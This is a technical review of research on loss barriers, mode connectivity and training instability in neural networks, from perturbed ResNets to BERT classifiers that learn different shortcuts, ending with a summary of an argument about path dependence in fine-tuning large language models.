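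Joining the early layers of one network, A, to the later layers of another, B, is a direct way to distinguish a shared solution from side-by-side solutions. With side-by-side solutions, the combined network would fail because B's weights hardly respond to A's features. Zhou and colleagues found that the combination works for their connected networks without any extra trained layer in between. Their networks therefore represented ordinary test images in compatible ways, which is much better evidence of a shared solution than a low barrier is. The experiments don't show how the networks would treat unusual images.

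### Connected networks that disagree

In *On Convexity and Linear Mode Connectivity in Neural Networks*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2022) looked for low loss between many split copies at once by training the copies and taking random weighted averages of all the endpoints. When the copies split late enough, nearly every average had a lower training loss than the nearest endpoint, while a random step of the same length from that endpoint almost always raised the loss. This held for LeNet and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and for a network that reproduces a piece of recorded music. The low-loss region extended in many directions, and the researchers found no sign of a limit to the number of directions among 300 LeNet endpoints.

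They then counted the training images that every endpoint in such a region classified correctly. For LeNet, this shared set was substantially smaller than the average number of images a single network classified correctly, and the set shared across several regions was smaller still. If the regions were exact reorderings of one another, including more of them should not shrink the shared set.

The data from Yunis and colleagues give limited support to their summary's claim that networks share only a small number of correct predictions even when accuracy is high. The ResNet-20 endpoints classified almost all the training images correctly and agreed on more than 99% of them. The large gaps appeared only in LeNets, which did not fit the training data perfectly. Requiring every network to be right is also a strict test, since ten networks that were each right 70% of the time, with unrelated errors,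 would all be right on less than 3% of the images. The LeNet result still shows that connected networks can differ on individual examples, consistent with the differences that Frankle and Fort found on test images.

### When theory predicts a match

The strongest theoretical case for a shared solution comes from networks with one very wide hidden layer. Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues (2024), in *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*, study networks whose output is an average over $N$ neurons:

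$$f(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x).$$

The theorem covers two such networks trained independently with SGD for the same total time, from random weights drawn from the same distribution. For any error tolerance and any probability below 1, there is a width beyond which the networks connect after reordering with at least that probability, provided the training steps are small enough. Here, connecting means that mixing the weights gives the same output as mixing the outputs, within the tolerance, for almost every input. With squared loss, the barrier is then no larger than a chosen tolerance.

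The theorem assumes inputs and initial weights of limited size, a step size that changes smoothly, and a nonlinear function $\sigma$ that is bounded and has limited slope. It also assumes some technical smoothness conditions. Requiring $\sigma$ to be bounded rules out ReLU, although Ferbach and colleagues say a weaker condition could replace this requirement.

The proof relies on the fact that individual neurons in such a wide layer barely affect one another. Each responds to the combined output of all the others, which is nearly the same in both runs. At any moment in training, the neurons in both networks therefore behave almost like independent draws from the same distribution. Two large samples from one distribution can be paired so that partners are close together. If each neuron had a single weight, you could sort both lists and pair them in order. For neurons with more weights, optimal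 transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another over the least total distance, gives the pairing and shows how quickly the gaps between partners shrink as the layer widens.

Under these conditions, the two networks also compute nearly the same function, because each averages over a large sample from the same distribution. They therefore come close to reaching "the same endpoint" in the strictest sense, unlike the CIFAR-100 networks that disagreed on a fifth of their test images.

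For deeper networks, Ferbach and colleagues have to assume that the neurons' weights are independent, which is true at initialisation but unproven after training. For an error of $\epsilon$, each layer then needs about $(1/\epsilon)^m$ neurons, where $m$ is the width required of the previous layer. Leaving out constants, an error of one half with five inputs would require 32 neurons in the first layer and about 4 billion in the second. They prove that this growth is unavoidable for spread-out random weights, but it slows if the weights lie mostly in a few directions. In their MNIST experiments, barriers after matching tended to be higher when the weights or activations varied in more directions, though the trend was less clear at the highest learning rate and with Adam.

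Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, prove that connectivity can also fail as badly as one likes. Their construction extends the earlier example of rescaling in the two-unit network. If we rescale by a factor of $g$ instead of 4, the midpoint between the original and the rescaled copy returns

$$\frac{1+g}{2}\cdot\frac{1+1/g}{2}\,x=\frac{2+g+1/g}{4}\,x.$$

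For $g=100$ this is about $25.5x$, and the barrier grows without limit as $g$ increases. Zhao and colleagues show that, under a mild extra condition, reordering the last hidden layer does not remove the barrier. They do not rule out that also reordering other layers would help.

Limiting the size of the weights also limits the barrier between rescaled copies, which may be why such extreme cases rarely appear in practice. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, which in this example is more than two thousand times as large for $g=100$ as for the original. Zhao and colleagues suggest that SGD reaches only a small part of all the minima. They also prove that if a path of constant loss with small curvature $\kappa$ joins two networks a distance $d$ apart, the straight line between them stays within about $\kappa d^2/8$ of weights with that same loss, which limits how far the loss on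 the line can rise.

### What makes neurons line up across runs

Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, ask what would make the same neuron learn the same feature in every run. They study layers whose weights have the form

$$W_{\text{eff}} = F + D\odot W,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies corresponding entries. Training changes only $W$, while $F$ and $D$ are fixed numbers that all runs share. A $D$ made of zeros and ones, for example, prevents each neuron from learning weights for certain inputs. Swapping two neurons' trainable weights then generally changes the network's function, so the permutation symmetry is formally gone.

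Removing the symmetry in this way was not enough to connect the networks. With $F=0$, fully connected networks on MNIST had a high barrier without matching, much like ordinary ones, and matching lowered it. This happens because real inputs are highly correlated, so a neuron cut off from one pixel can often get the same information from others.

The key factor is how large a neuron's weights must be for it to take over another neuron's feature. Suppose a signal appears at full strength in one input and at a hundredth of that strength in another. A neuron connected only to the weak input needs a weight of 100 to read the signal, while one connected to the strong input needs a weight of 1. Both can represent the feature, but training tends to favour small weights, so the neuron connected to the strong input will usually learn it. Bürgin and colleagues' main result is that neurons line up when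 every such exchange would require large weights, given the inputs the layer actually receives.

Large values in $F$ can impose a large penalty on exchanging neurons. With such values, fully connected networks were linearly mode connected without matching, and ResNets were to some degree. The neurons' original order was then almost as good as the best order that activation matching could find.

The data must also vary in enough directions for the fixed parts of different neurons to stay distinguishable. Bürgin and colleagues tested this with 64 neurons per layer and artificial data of adjustable dimension. Training accuracy at the midpoint fell by 46.4 percentage points with two-dimensional data, 15.7 with eight dimensions and 6.1 with thirty-two. Each figure is an average over two pairs of networks. In two dimensions, 64 neurons are crowded together, and many pairs can swap places with little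 effect.

This kind of connectivity comes partly from the architecture. When $F$ is much larger than the trained part, two runs share most of their effective weights before training begins. Bürgin and colleagues prove that if the two runs' weights for such a ReLU layer are mixed, the layer's output is then close to the same mix of their outputs. Under the same condition, a two-layer ReLU network stays close to one with random, untrained features and cannot approximate some functions well.

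## Networks that differ by one weight at the start of training

Two runs that share every initial weight and every later random choice produce exactly the same network. Kwok and colleagues used this fact to find out how small a difference can make two runs end in different basins.

### One controlled change

Frankle and colleagues' copies received new noise at every step after the split, so a barrier between them could mean that training amplifies tiny differences, or only that thousands of separate differences add up. Kwok and colleagues separated these two explanations with a different procedure:

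1. Train a network for $t$ steps.
2. Copy it and change the copy's weights slightly.
3. Finish training both networks with the same data order, the same image distortions and deterministic arithmetic.
4. Measure how much the finished networks differ.

When they skipped the change in step 2, the two networks came out identical, so nothing else was pushing them apart.

The experiments used two kinds of perturbation. A batch perturbation moves the weights along the gradient for one extra batch of examples, much like an additional training step. A Gaussian perturbation adds random numbers to the weights. The experiments measured the size of each as a percentage of the size of the initial weights. They also compared a single perturbation the size of ordinary training noise with noise that continued until the end of training. The single perturbation gave lower barriers, so perturbing the weights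 once tends to understate the instability of normal training.

The main experiments used a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD for 25,000 steps. The learning rate rose during the first 2% of training and then fell steadily.

### The first few hundred steps

Kwok and colleagues found that a perturbation of 0.01% at initialisation produced a large barrier in training loss. They then applied changes of this strength to fewer and fewer weights, and changing a single weight still produced a barrier. That change is well below the rounding noise of ordinary hardware.

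The same perturbations had far less effect when applied 0.5% of the way through training, at step 125, about a third of the way through the first epoch. The learning rate was still rising then, so smaller training steps cannot explain the gain in stability. Halfway through training, only perturbations of about 10% left any barrier.

The direction of the change also mattered later in training, when the network withstood random changes better than changes along a gradient. At initialisation, both kinds led to high barriers. A network's stability to ordinary training noise may therefore differ from its stability to other disturbances. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports a similar effect of timing in grokking, where a network starts to generalise long after fitting its training data. The later a temporary change in regularisation began, the smaller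 the final barrier between the disturbed and undisturbed runs.

A standard approximation suggests how a tiny difference could grow so quickly. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two networks' weights, $\eta$ the learning rate and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. One step of gradient descent gives

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I-\eta H)\,\delta_t.$$

In a direction where the loss has curvature $h$, each gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the difference between the two networks' weights by $1-\eta h$. The difference shrinks if $h$ is between 0 and $2/\eta$. It grows if $h$ is negative, meaning the loss curves downward, or if $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $h=-1$, the factor is 1.1, which would turn a difference of $10^{-10}$ into 1 in about 240 steps.

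Growth of this kind would be exponential, but Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the networks nor the barrier grew exponentially over training. The approximation is therefore at best a partial explanation. It fits the finding in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025), though, that large steps can make training chaotic. For a small ReLU network trained on part of CIFAR-10, the final loss formed a fractal pattern as the initial weights varied, so neighbouring starting points could lead to quite different results.

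### Settings that make training more stable

Kwok and colleagues repeated the ResNet experiments with one setting changed at a time. Making the warm-up ten times as long, so that it covered 20% of training, made the networks more stable. Switching to ResNet-8, a shallower and wider network with a similar number of weights, helped more than any other single change. Networks trained with Adam were less stable than those trained with SGD. Combining ResNet-8 with the longer warm-up improved stability more than either change alone, but perturbations at initialisation still produced a barrier.

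It is unclear how batch size and weight decay affect stability. In their main text, Kwok and colleagues report that larger batches increased stability and weight decay reduced it, but an appendix gives the opposite result for both. Altıntaş and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that neither made much difference, while gradient clipping, which limits the size of each step, helped keep networks connected.

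The simplest networks in earlier splitting experiments stayed connected from the start even under continuing noise, so Kwok and colleagues go too far in calling instability near initialisation universal. Altıntaş and colleagues used one such network, with a single hidden layer, to look for the features that break connectivity. Restricting each neuron to a small patch of the image did little to reduce connectivity. Barriers rose when neurons at different positions also had to share weights, as they do in convolutional networks such as ResNets.

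### A different function or a different order

Kwok and colleagues tested whether the changed weight had only led the same features to develop in different neurons. They applied weight matching to the trained networks, and the barriers did not fall. They point out that weight matching usually lowers the barrier between independently trained networks at least somewhat, even where other methods do better. Because it did not do so here, they conclude that the networks had probably learned to compute different functions.

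One weakness of this argument is that the two copies begin with their neurons in the same order, and some of that alignment may survive training. Weight matching minimises the distance between weights, so it may select the original order even if another order has a lower barrier. Searching for an order with a low loss at the midpoint, as Ito and colleagues did, would be a stronger test of the perturbed copies, but Kwok and colleagues do not report such a search.

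Sharma and colleagues also showed, using VGG-16s, that copies of one network can diverge in a setting where independent runs can be matched by reordering their units. If such a reordering exists for two independent runs, one probably exists for two copies as well.

Width complicates the comparison further. One weight was about a millionth of the network, so this ResNet-20 was roughly twice the standard width. Kiss and colleagues' independently trained ResNet-20s of that width also kept large barriers after weight matching. Very wide networks can connect even without weight matching, with their solutions side by side in different neurons. A perturbed copy of a very wide network might therefore show no barrier with the original and still compute a different function. The barriers that Kwok and colleagues measured may reflect a lack of spare neurons as well as a difference in function.

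Their comparison of internal representations avoids the problem of neuron order. Let $X$ be a table of a layer's outputs, with one row per image and one column per neuron. The product $XX^\top$ then records how similar the layer makes each pair of images. The researchers compared these similarities between the two networks, using a measure called Angular CKA on the last residual block. Reordering the neurons replaces $X$ with $XP$, and

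$$(XP)(XP)^\top = XPP^\top X^\top = XX^\top,$$

so a reordering cannot change the result.

The representations differed more after earlier and larger perturbations, and pairs with higher barriers were generally less alike. Averaging two ResNets' predictions improved accuracy more when their representations were less alike, which suggests that these networks made different mistakes. This is better evidence of a real difference than the failure of weight matching, but it does not show that the networks used different mechanisms, because they could rely on the same cues and weigh them differently. Networks with no barrier between them also had somewhat different representations.

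### How differently the networks behave

In an earlier experiment, Summers and Dinneen (2021) compared the networks' answers directly. For *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, they trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 a hundred times for each of several sources of randomness, varying only that source. In one set, the runs differed only in the last binary digit of one initial weight. The table gives the share of test images on which two networks disagreed, and how much averaging their predictions improved accuracy.

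| Difference between runs | Disagreement | Gain from averaging (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All initial weights | 10.7% | 1.82 |
| Data order | 10.6% | 1.81 |
| Rounding in the graphics-processor software | 10.5% | 1.76 |
| One digit of one initial weight | 10.6% | 1.82 |
| All sources of randomness together | 10.7% | 1.82 |

By these measures, changing one digit had as much effect as drawing a new set of initial weights. The result was similar for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, where disagreement was 20.6% after a one-digit change and 20.7% when all sources of randomness varied. Perturbed copies therefore seem to differ about as much as independently trained networks. If independent runs share the strong directions that Ito and colleagues found, perturbed copies probably share them too.

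The rounding result is the most troublesome for a developer who wants to reproduce a network. Unless the arithmetic is also deterministic, repeating a run with the same code, data and seeds gives a network that classifies a tenth of the test images differently from the first.

Differences in behaviour usually persist even when runs split much later than the point at which barriers disappear. When Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs, final accuracy still varied nearly as much as when the runs diverged from the start. Frankle and colleagues' ResNet-20 copies, by comparison, had no barrier if they split after about epoch five.

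Networks can differ on many individual answers without one being better than another. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, confirmed the effect of a one-digit change, although the effect depended on the length of training. Jordan also tested whether some seeds are better than others. In 60,000 runs of the same CIFAR-10 recipe, some pairs of networks differed by more than a percentage point in test accuracy. But the quarter of networks that scored highest on one half of the test images scored only 0.02 points above average on the other half. The apparent differences in quality came almost entirely from the choice of test images.

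However, when Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet and tested them on images from a different source, their accuracy varied more than chance could explain, so some runs really were better than others. Networks with similar accuracy on ordinary test images can therefore perform differently on unfamiliar ones. The experiment did not identify which features the networks relied on.

### Pretrained networks

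Fine-tuning usually starts in a much more stable state than training from random weights. Kwok and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, and did the reverse. When they started from fully pretrained networks, perturbations of up to 1% produced barriers of at most 0.01. Networks that had completed only 0.24% of their pretraining behaved more like untrained ones.

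The fully pretrained copies still moved far apart during fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. A perturbation of 0.001% near the start left the finished copies 39.4 units apart, and one a thousand times larger left them 40.4 units apart. The barrier was zero in both cases, so the copies stayed in one basin even though their weights were extremely sensitive to a small change.

More pretraining did not always bring more stability. Kwok and colleagues took MultiBERT, a set of reproductions of the language model BERT, and fine-tuned checkpoints from pretraining steps 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 on five language tasks. The final checkpoint gave the largest barriers on two tasks, QNLI (deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question) and RTE (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). It still gave the best accuracy after fine-tuning, with 91% on QNLI against 84% for the earliest checkpoint.

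The same tendency appeared in OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, during fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning started from three checkpoints, which had seen 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and later checkpoints led to higher barriers. Among image transformers, a model with an extra round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as the same model without it.

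Kwok and colleagues suggest that long pretraining may fit a model so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle. They cite the final MultiBERT checkpoint's lower accuracy on QNLI before fine-tuning, which was 44% against 52% and 54% for the earlier checkpoints. All three scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they are weak evidence. The fine-tuning results are averages of only two runs, but they show that starting from a pretrained model does not guarantee that runs end in the same basin. This matters more when different basins correspond to different rules for answering.

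Pretraining can be sensitive to small perturbations well after the start. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, trained a language model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps and perturbed it at several points, keeping all later batches the same. A perturbation of one part in 100,000 at step 2,000 changed the model's most likely next token in 35.7% of cases after 200 more steps. In runs followed for 1,000 steps, perturbations at step 2,000 changed about 27% of these predictions, and perturbations at step 4,000 changed 1 to 1.5%. The perturbations barely changed the average loss, partly because many of the changed predictions had been between tokens with nearly equal probability.

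Much of this pattern follows the learning rate, which had a correlation of 0.98 with the later divergence of the training updates across ten checkpoints. The effect was much smaller in a version of OLMo-1B, where about 2.3% of predictions changed. Liu and colleagues did not measure barriers, so the perturbed models may have stayed in one basin.

### When training forgets its starting point

A run can be sensitive to a single weight even when the effects of some general properties of its initial weights fade during training. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, studied one such property, the overall scale of the weights. They trained ResNet-9s on CIFAR-10 from random weights drawn at different scales, the largest 25 times the smallest, and measured how much average test accuracy varied with scale. The table gives this range for batches of 128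 images.

| Training procedure | Range in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
| The same, 5,000 epochs instead of 300 | about 26 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| Tuned SGD with momentum, weight decay and distorted images | 0.0 |

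With SGD at the lowest learning rate, accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, even though every network fitted more than 99.5% of its training images. Much longer training did not help. The tuned recipe removed the effect and reached 94.2% accuracy, although the comparison for this recipe covered only the smallest and largest scales.

A model with two weights shows why the recipe matters more than the number of epochs. Its output is $abx$, and its loss is $(abx-y)^2$. Write $g$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the product $ab$. A step of gradient descent changes $a$ by $-\eta g b$ and $b$ by $-\eta g a$, so the imbalance $D=a^2-b^2$ becomes

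$$D' = (a-\eta g b)^2-(b-\eta g a)^2 = (1-\eta^2g^2)\,D.$$

The terms in $\eta$ cancel, leaving only a change proportional to $\eta^2$. With very small steps, the model therefore keeps nearly all of its initial imbalance no matter how long it trains. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ shrinks both weights and reduces $D$ at a rate proportional to $\eta\lambda$. Adam scales the two updates separately, so the terms in $\eta$ no longer cancel. Das and colleagues use these rates to explain the order of their results, though they have not proved that the rates hold for ResNets.

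Training can remove the influence of the initial scale without bringing networks to the same basin. Das and colleagues compared average accuracies, and two networks can be equally accurate with a high barrier between them. Adam, for example, reduced the influence of the initial scale in their experiments but made the ResNets of Kwok and colleagues more sensitive to small perturbations.

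## Fine-tuned text classifiers that follow different rules

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks separated by a barrier also reach their answers in different ways, which the barrier alone does not show. They grouped many fine-tuned copies of one language model by the barriers between them, then tested each group on diagnostic data. On the task with the clearest result, one group relied mainly on which words two sentences share, while the other was more sensitive to grammatical structure.

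### Three tasks and their shortcuts

All the copies start from the same BERT, a language model from 2018 with about 110 million weights. Each copy gets a new final layer, the classifier head, which turns BERT's output into an answer. Fine-tuning then changes all the weights. The copies differ only in the head's random initial weights and the order of the training examples.

In the first task, MNLI, the model reads two sentences and judges whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Juneja and colleagues used 100 classifiers from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test data, and pairs of them gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples on average.

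A simple shortcut that works well on MNLI is to answer yes whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. It correctly predicts that "Finally she turned back to him" implies "She turned to him", but wrongly predicts that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) counts 2,158 MNLI training examples that fit this shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the first sentence only, so a model can handle them with a second shortcut and keep the first.

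The same paper introduced HANS, a diagnostic set of sentence pairs on which such shortcuts fail. On pairs whose sentences swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor" and "the lawyer", McCoy and colleagues' 100 models scored from 0% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The second task, QQP, contains about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the model judges whether the two questions in a pair are duplicates. The diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, contains pairs made by scrambling the word order of such questions. *PAWS* (2019) gives the example of flights from New York to Florida and flights from Florida to New York, which use the same words but differ in meaning. A BERT trained on QQP scored over 90% on QQP but only 33% on the scrambled pairs. Adding 12,000 scrambled pairs to its training data raised its score on them to 85%, so BERT can learn to use word order when trained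 on examples that depend on it.

In CoLA, the third task, the model judges whether an English sentence is acceptable. For example, "Betsy buttered the toast" is acceptable, but "Betsy buttered at the toast" is not. The diagnostic sentences come from different linguistics papers than the training sentences. Juneja and colleagues trained 100 models on QQP and 48 on CoLA, where only the data order varied.

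### The convexity gap

The loss barrier compares each point on the line with the two ends, so it can miss a ridge that rises from the bottom of a dip. Juneja and colleagues therefore defined the *convexity gap*, the largest barrier on any stretch of the line:

$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\max_{0\le\beta,\gamma\le 1} B(\theta_\beta,\theta_\gamma),\qquad \theta_\gamma=(1-\gamma)\theta_A+\gamma\theta_B.$$

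Here $B$ is the version of the barrier that subtracts a weighted average of the losses at the two ends. The whole line is one of the stretches, so the convexity gap is at least as large as the barrier.

Suppose the loss is 1.0 at both ends, 0.4 at the quarter and three-quarter points, and 0.6 in the middle, and changes linearly between these points. The barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds 1.0. Between the two low points, however, the loss rises from 0.4 to 0.6, so the convexity gap is 0.2. The difference between the two measures matters here because the loss between two fine-tuned models often falls below the loss at either one. A convexity gap of zero means that the loss is convex along the line, so its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between any two of its points.

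For every pair of models on a task, Juneja and colleagues measured the loss on 512 ordinary examples at every tenth of the line between the two models. They then treated the gaps as distances and applied spectral clustering, which represents each model as a point, puts models with small gaps close together, and divides the points into clusters. The difference between a model's distances to the two cluster centres measures how firmly it belongs to one cluster.

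### What the clusters do

On MNLI, the smaller cluster contained 12 of the 100 models. Juneja and colleagues illustrate the barriers with the five models that scored best on the word-overlap part of HANS and the five that scored worst. In their plots, the ordinary MNLI loss showed no barrier between two of the best models or between two of the worst, but lines between one of the best and one of the worst tended to cross a barrier.

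They also plotted the loss on planes through three models. The loss rose somewhat in the middle even when all three came from the same group, and it rose more when the groups were mixed. Low barriers between pairs of models therefore did not make the loss convex across the whole region between them.

The table gives each cluster's average score. F1 and the Matthews correlation are summary scores whose maximum is 1.

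| Task | Score | Ordinary data, larger cluster | Ordinary data, smaller cluster | Diagnostic data, larger cluster | Diagnostic data, smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | Matthews correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The MNLI diagnostic scores cover only HANS pairs for which the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. Models in the smaller cluster gave that wrong answer about 90% of the time. Models in the larger cluster gave it 70% of the time, which is still worse than guessing, so they also relied on the shortcut.

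The evidence that models in the larger cluster use syntax comes from another part of HANS, where the second sentence repeats a complete clause of the first. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept". Models in the larger cluster tended to do worse on such pairs. Juneja and colleagues conclude that these models use a grammatical shortcut, treating every complete phrase in a sentence as implied by it. A model has to recognise phrases to make this mistake consistently.

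"Word overlap" only approximately describes the smaller cluster, though. The first sentence about the artist contains every word of the second, so a model that strictly applied the word-overlap shortcut would get this example wrong too. Yet models in the smaller cluster tended to do better on such pairs. The two clusters behave differently, but neither follows a single simple rule.

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) studied the ten best and ten worst of the same 100 models on HANS. Like Zhou and colleagues, they joined one model's early layers to another's later layers. Joins in the first three quarters of the network barely lowered accuracy on MNLI. Later joins lowered it a lot when the two models came from different groups, but barely when they came from the same group. The two groups therefore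 share most of their processing and differ mainly in the last few layers.

The other two tasks support the result less well. On QQP, the clusters' diagnostic scores differed by only 0.012, and the clusters were easier to tell apart on ordinary data than on PAWS-QQP. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that word order may not be what distinguishes these clusters. On CoLA, one model accounted for all the large convexity gaps. It also scored highest of the 48 models on the diagnostic data, which would happen about one time in 48 if the gaps and scores were unrelated.

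### Predicting behaviour from the cluster

Flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, are said to generalise better than sharp ones, though this is disputed. If the models that did worse on HANS lay in sharper minima, that might also explain the barriers. Juneja and colleagues therefore measured each model's sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a tiny box around its weights.

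In the 2023 published version of Juneja and colleagues' paper, a model's position between the two MNLI clusters had a correlation of magnitude 0.67 with its accuracy on the word-overlap part of HANS, while sharpness had a correlation of 0.24. Cluster position thus accounts for about 45% of the variation in accuracy between models, and sharpness for about 6%. On QQP, cluster position had a correlation of 0.64 with the PAWS-QQP score.

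The convexity gap was also more informative than the ordinary barrier, which gave a correlation of 0.49 on MNLI. But the plain distance between two models' weights also produced strong clusters that predicted behaviour. Juneja and colleagues raise the possibility that distance matters most, and that the basins matter only because they keep the models apart. However, they found that distance and the convexity gap were related differently within clusters than between them, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

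Juneja and colleagues compared QQP models at steps 15,000, 25,000 and 34,110, the end of fine-tuning, to see whether longer training would move models from one cluster to the other. Some models near the boundary moved from the smaller cluster to the larger one. Models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre, so their membership became more fixed. The researchers suggest that a developer might use this pattern to predict a model's final shortcut early in training. But their first checkpoint was 44% of the way through fine-tuning, so the result does not show how much earlier a model's cluster is settled.

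### Limits of the BERT result

The clusters also differ in ordinary MNLI performance, by only half a percentage point, but that is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger cluster. Juneja and colleagues argue that the HANS scores do not merely reflect generally worse models in the smaller cluster, because models that did better on the repeated-clause examples tended to do worse on ordinary MNLI. They measured ordinary performance and the convexity gaps on the same validation data, which could exaggerate how closely the two are related.

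Cluster membership is also a matter of degree. Models in the larger cluster that lay near the boundary behaved somewhat more like those in the smaller one. A model's cluster is therefore not enough to determine how often it used the shortcut.

The researchers tried reordering neurons within each attention head, a part of BERT that moves information between words, using Ainsworth and colleagues' methods. The best match they found left every neuron in its place. This makes it unlikely that the basins are reordered copies of one another, though the search is biased towards the neuron order that all the models inherit from BERT.

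When Juneja and colleagues trained only the classifier head first, then the whole network, the convexity gaps shrank and the strong clustering disappeared. Training the head alone is a convex problem, so every run starts the second stage from nearly the same place. The head's random initialization is therefore a likely cause of the original split, although on CoLA the data order alone produced one outlier.

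A curved path can still join models that use different shortcuts. Juneja and colleagues found such a path from a model that did well on HANS to another that did poorly. Along this path, the ordinary loss stayed nearly constant, but performance on HANS got worse.

### Later and larger language models

BERT is small and old by current standards, and later studies of larger models each repeat only part of the experiment. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, 2023) measured how fine-tuned models behaved but not the loss barriers between them. They fine-tuned OPT language models with 125 million to 30 billion weights on as few as 16 MNLI examples and tested them on the word-overlap part of HANS. The smallest models did poorly. Most runs of models with at least 6.7 billion weights did at least as well on HANS as on MNLI when the researchers used HANS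 to choose which checkpoint to keep. Results varied widely between seeds, but the seed also determined which examples the model saw, so some of this variation came from the data.

Two studies of small language models trained from scratch found that models trained with different random seeds can learn different rules. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), the training data fitted two rules, one based on sentence structure and one based on word order. With some mixtures of data, most models applied one of the two rules almost every time. With one mixture, the scores of three-layer models clustered around 70%, while six-layer models mostly scored 100%, with a few at 0%. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found that seeds disagree most when the training data are moderately complex and moderately diverse. Models tended to learn the structural rule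 from more complex data and the word-order rule from simpler data. A split like BERT's may therefore depend as much on how evenly the data support two rules as on the model.

Seeds can also affect safety behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five runs of the same fine-tuning procedure for each combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a Llama model with about a billion weights ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every run, so the seed changed only the size of the effect.

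Other studies measured connectivity in models with billions of weights, but lacked diagnostic data to distinguish between competing shortcuts. Most used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a small addition, $W = W_0 + BA$, where $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices. In *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference*, Dold, Sommer and colleagues (2026) found barriers on straight lines between independently fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and curved paths that avoided them.

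These barriers are hard to interpret because Dold and colleagues mixed $A$ and $B$ separately. If one run learns $(A, B)$ and another learns $(-A, -B)$, they compute the same function because the product $BA$ is the same. But halfway between them, both matrices are zero, which removes everything fine-tuning added. Mixing the full weights $W$ would leave the function unchanged. A barrier between LoRA matrices can therefore come from a symmetry, like the barrier between reordered networks.

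*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) reports that barriers between LoRA-tuned language models grew with longer fine-tuning but stayed below 0.35, even at five times the reference length. It suggests this is because LoRA's small additions cannot take a model far from its pretrained basin. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares base models with their fine-tuned versions. Several models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights had no barrier to their base, but Llama-3.2-1B did, as did versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B with further pretraining on code or mathematics.

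Connectivity also depends on the task. Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, fine-tuned models with 8 to 9 billion weights on the same task in English and in another language. The two versions were mostly connected for question answering and for judging whether one sentence implies another, but not for mathematics. Only four combinations of model and language qualified for the mathematics test, and in two of them accuracy simply rose moving towards the version trained on the tested language. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure to connect because the two ends perform differently, but there is no barrier in the usual sense. The two versions also had different training data, so the result is weak evidence about runs that differ only in their seeds.

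### The argument from unfinished pretraining

A post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, extends the BERT result to much larger models. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* argues as follows:

1. Linearly connected models use similar mechanisms, so a training process that always produces connected models is roughly path independent.
2. Fine-tuned copies of BERT are often disconnected, while copies of RoBERTa and T5, two language models with longer pretraining, are connected.
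3. BERT's pretraining stopped well before convergence, the point where more training would bring little improvement. RoBERTa and T5 came closer to it.
4. The largest language models see their training data only about once, so they also stop far from convergence.
5. Fine-tuning them is therefore probably path dependent, and different runs will generalise differently to unfamiliar inputs.

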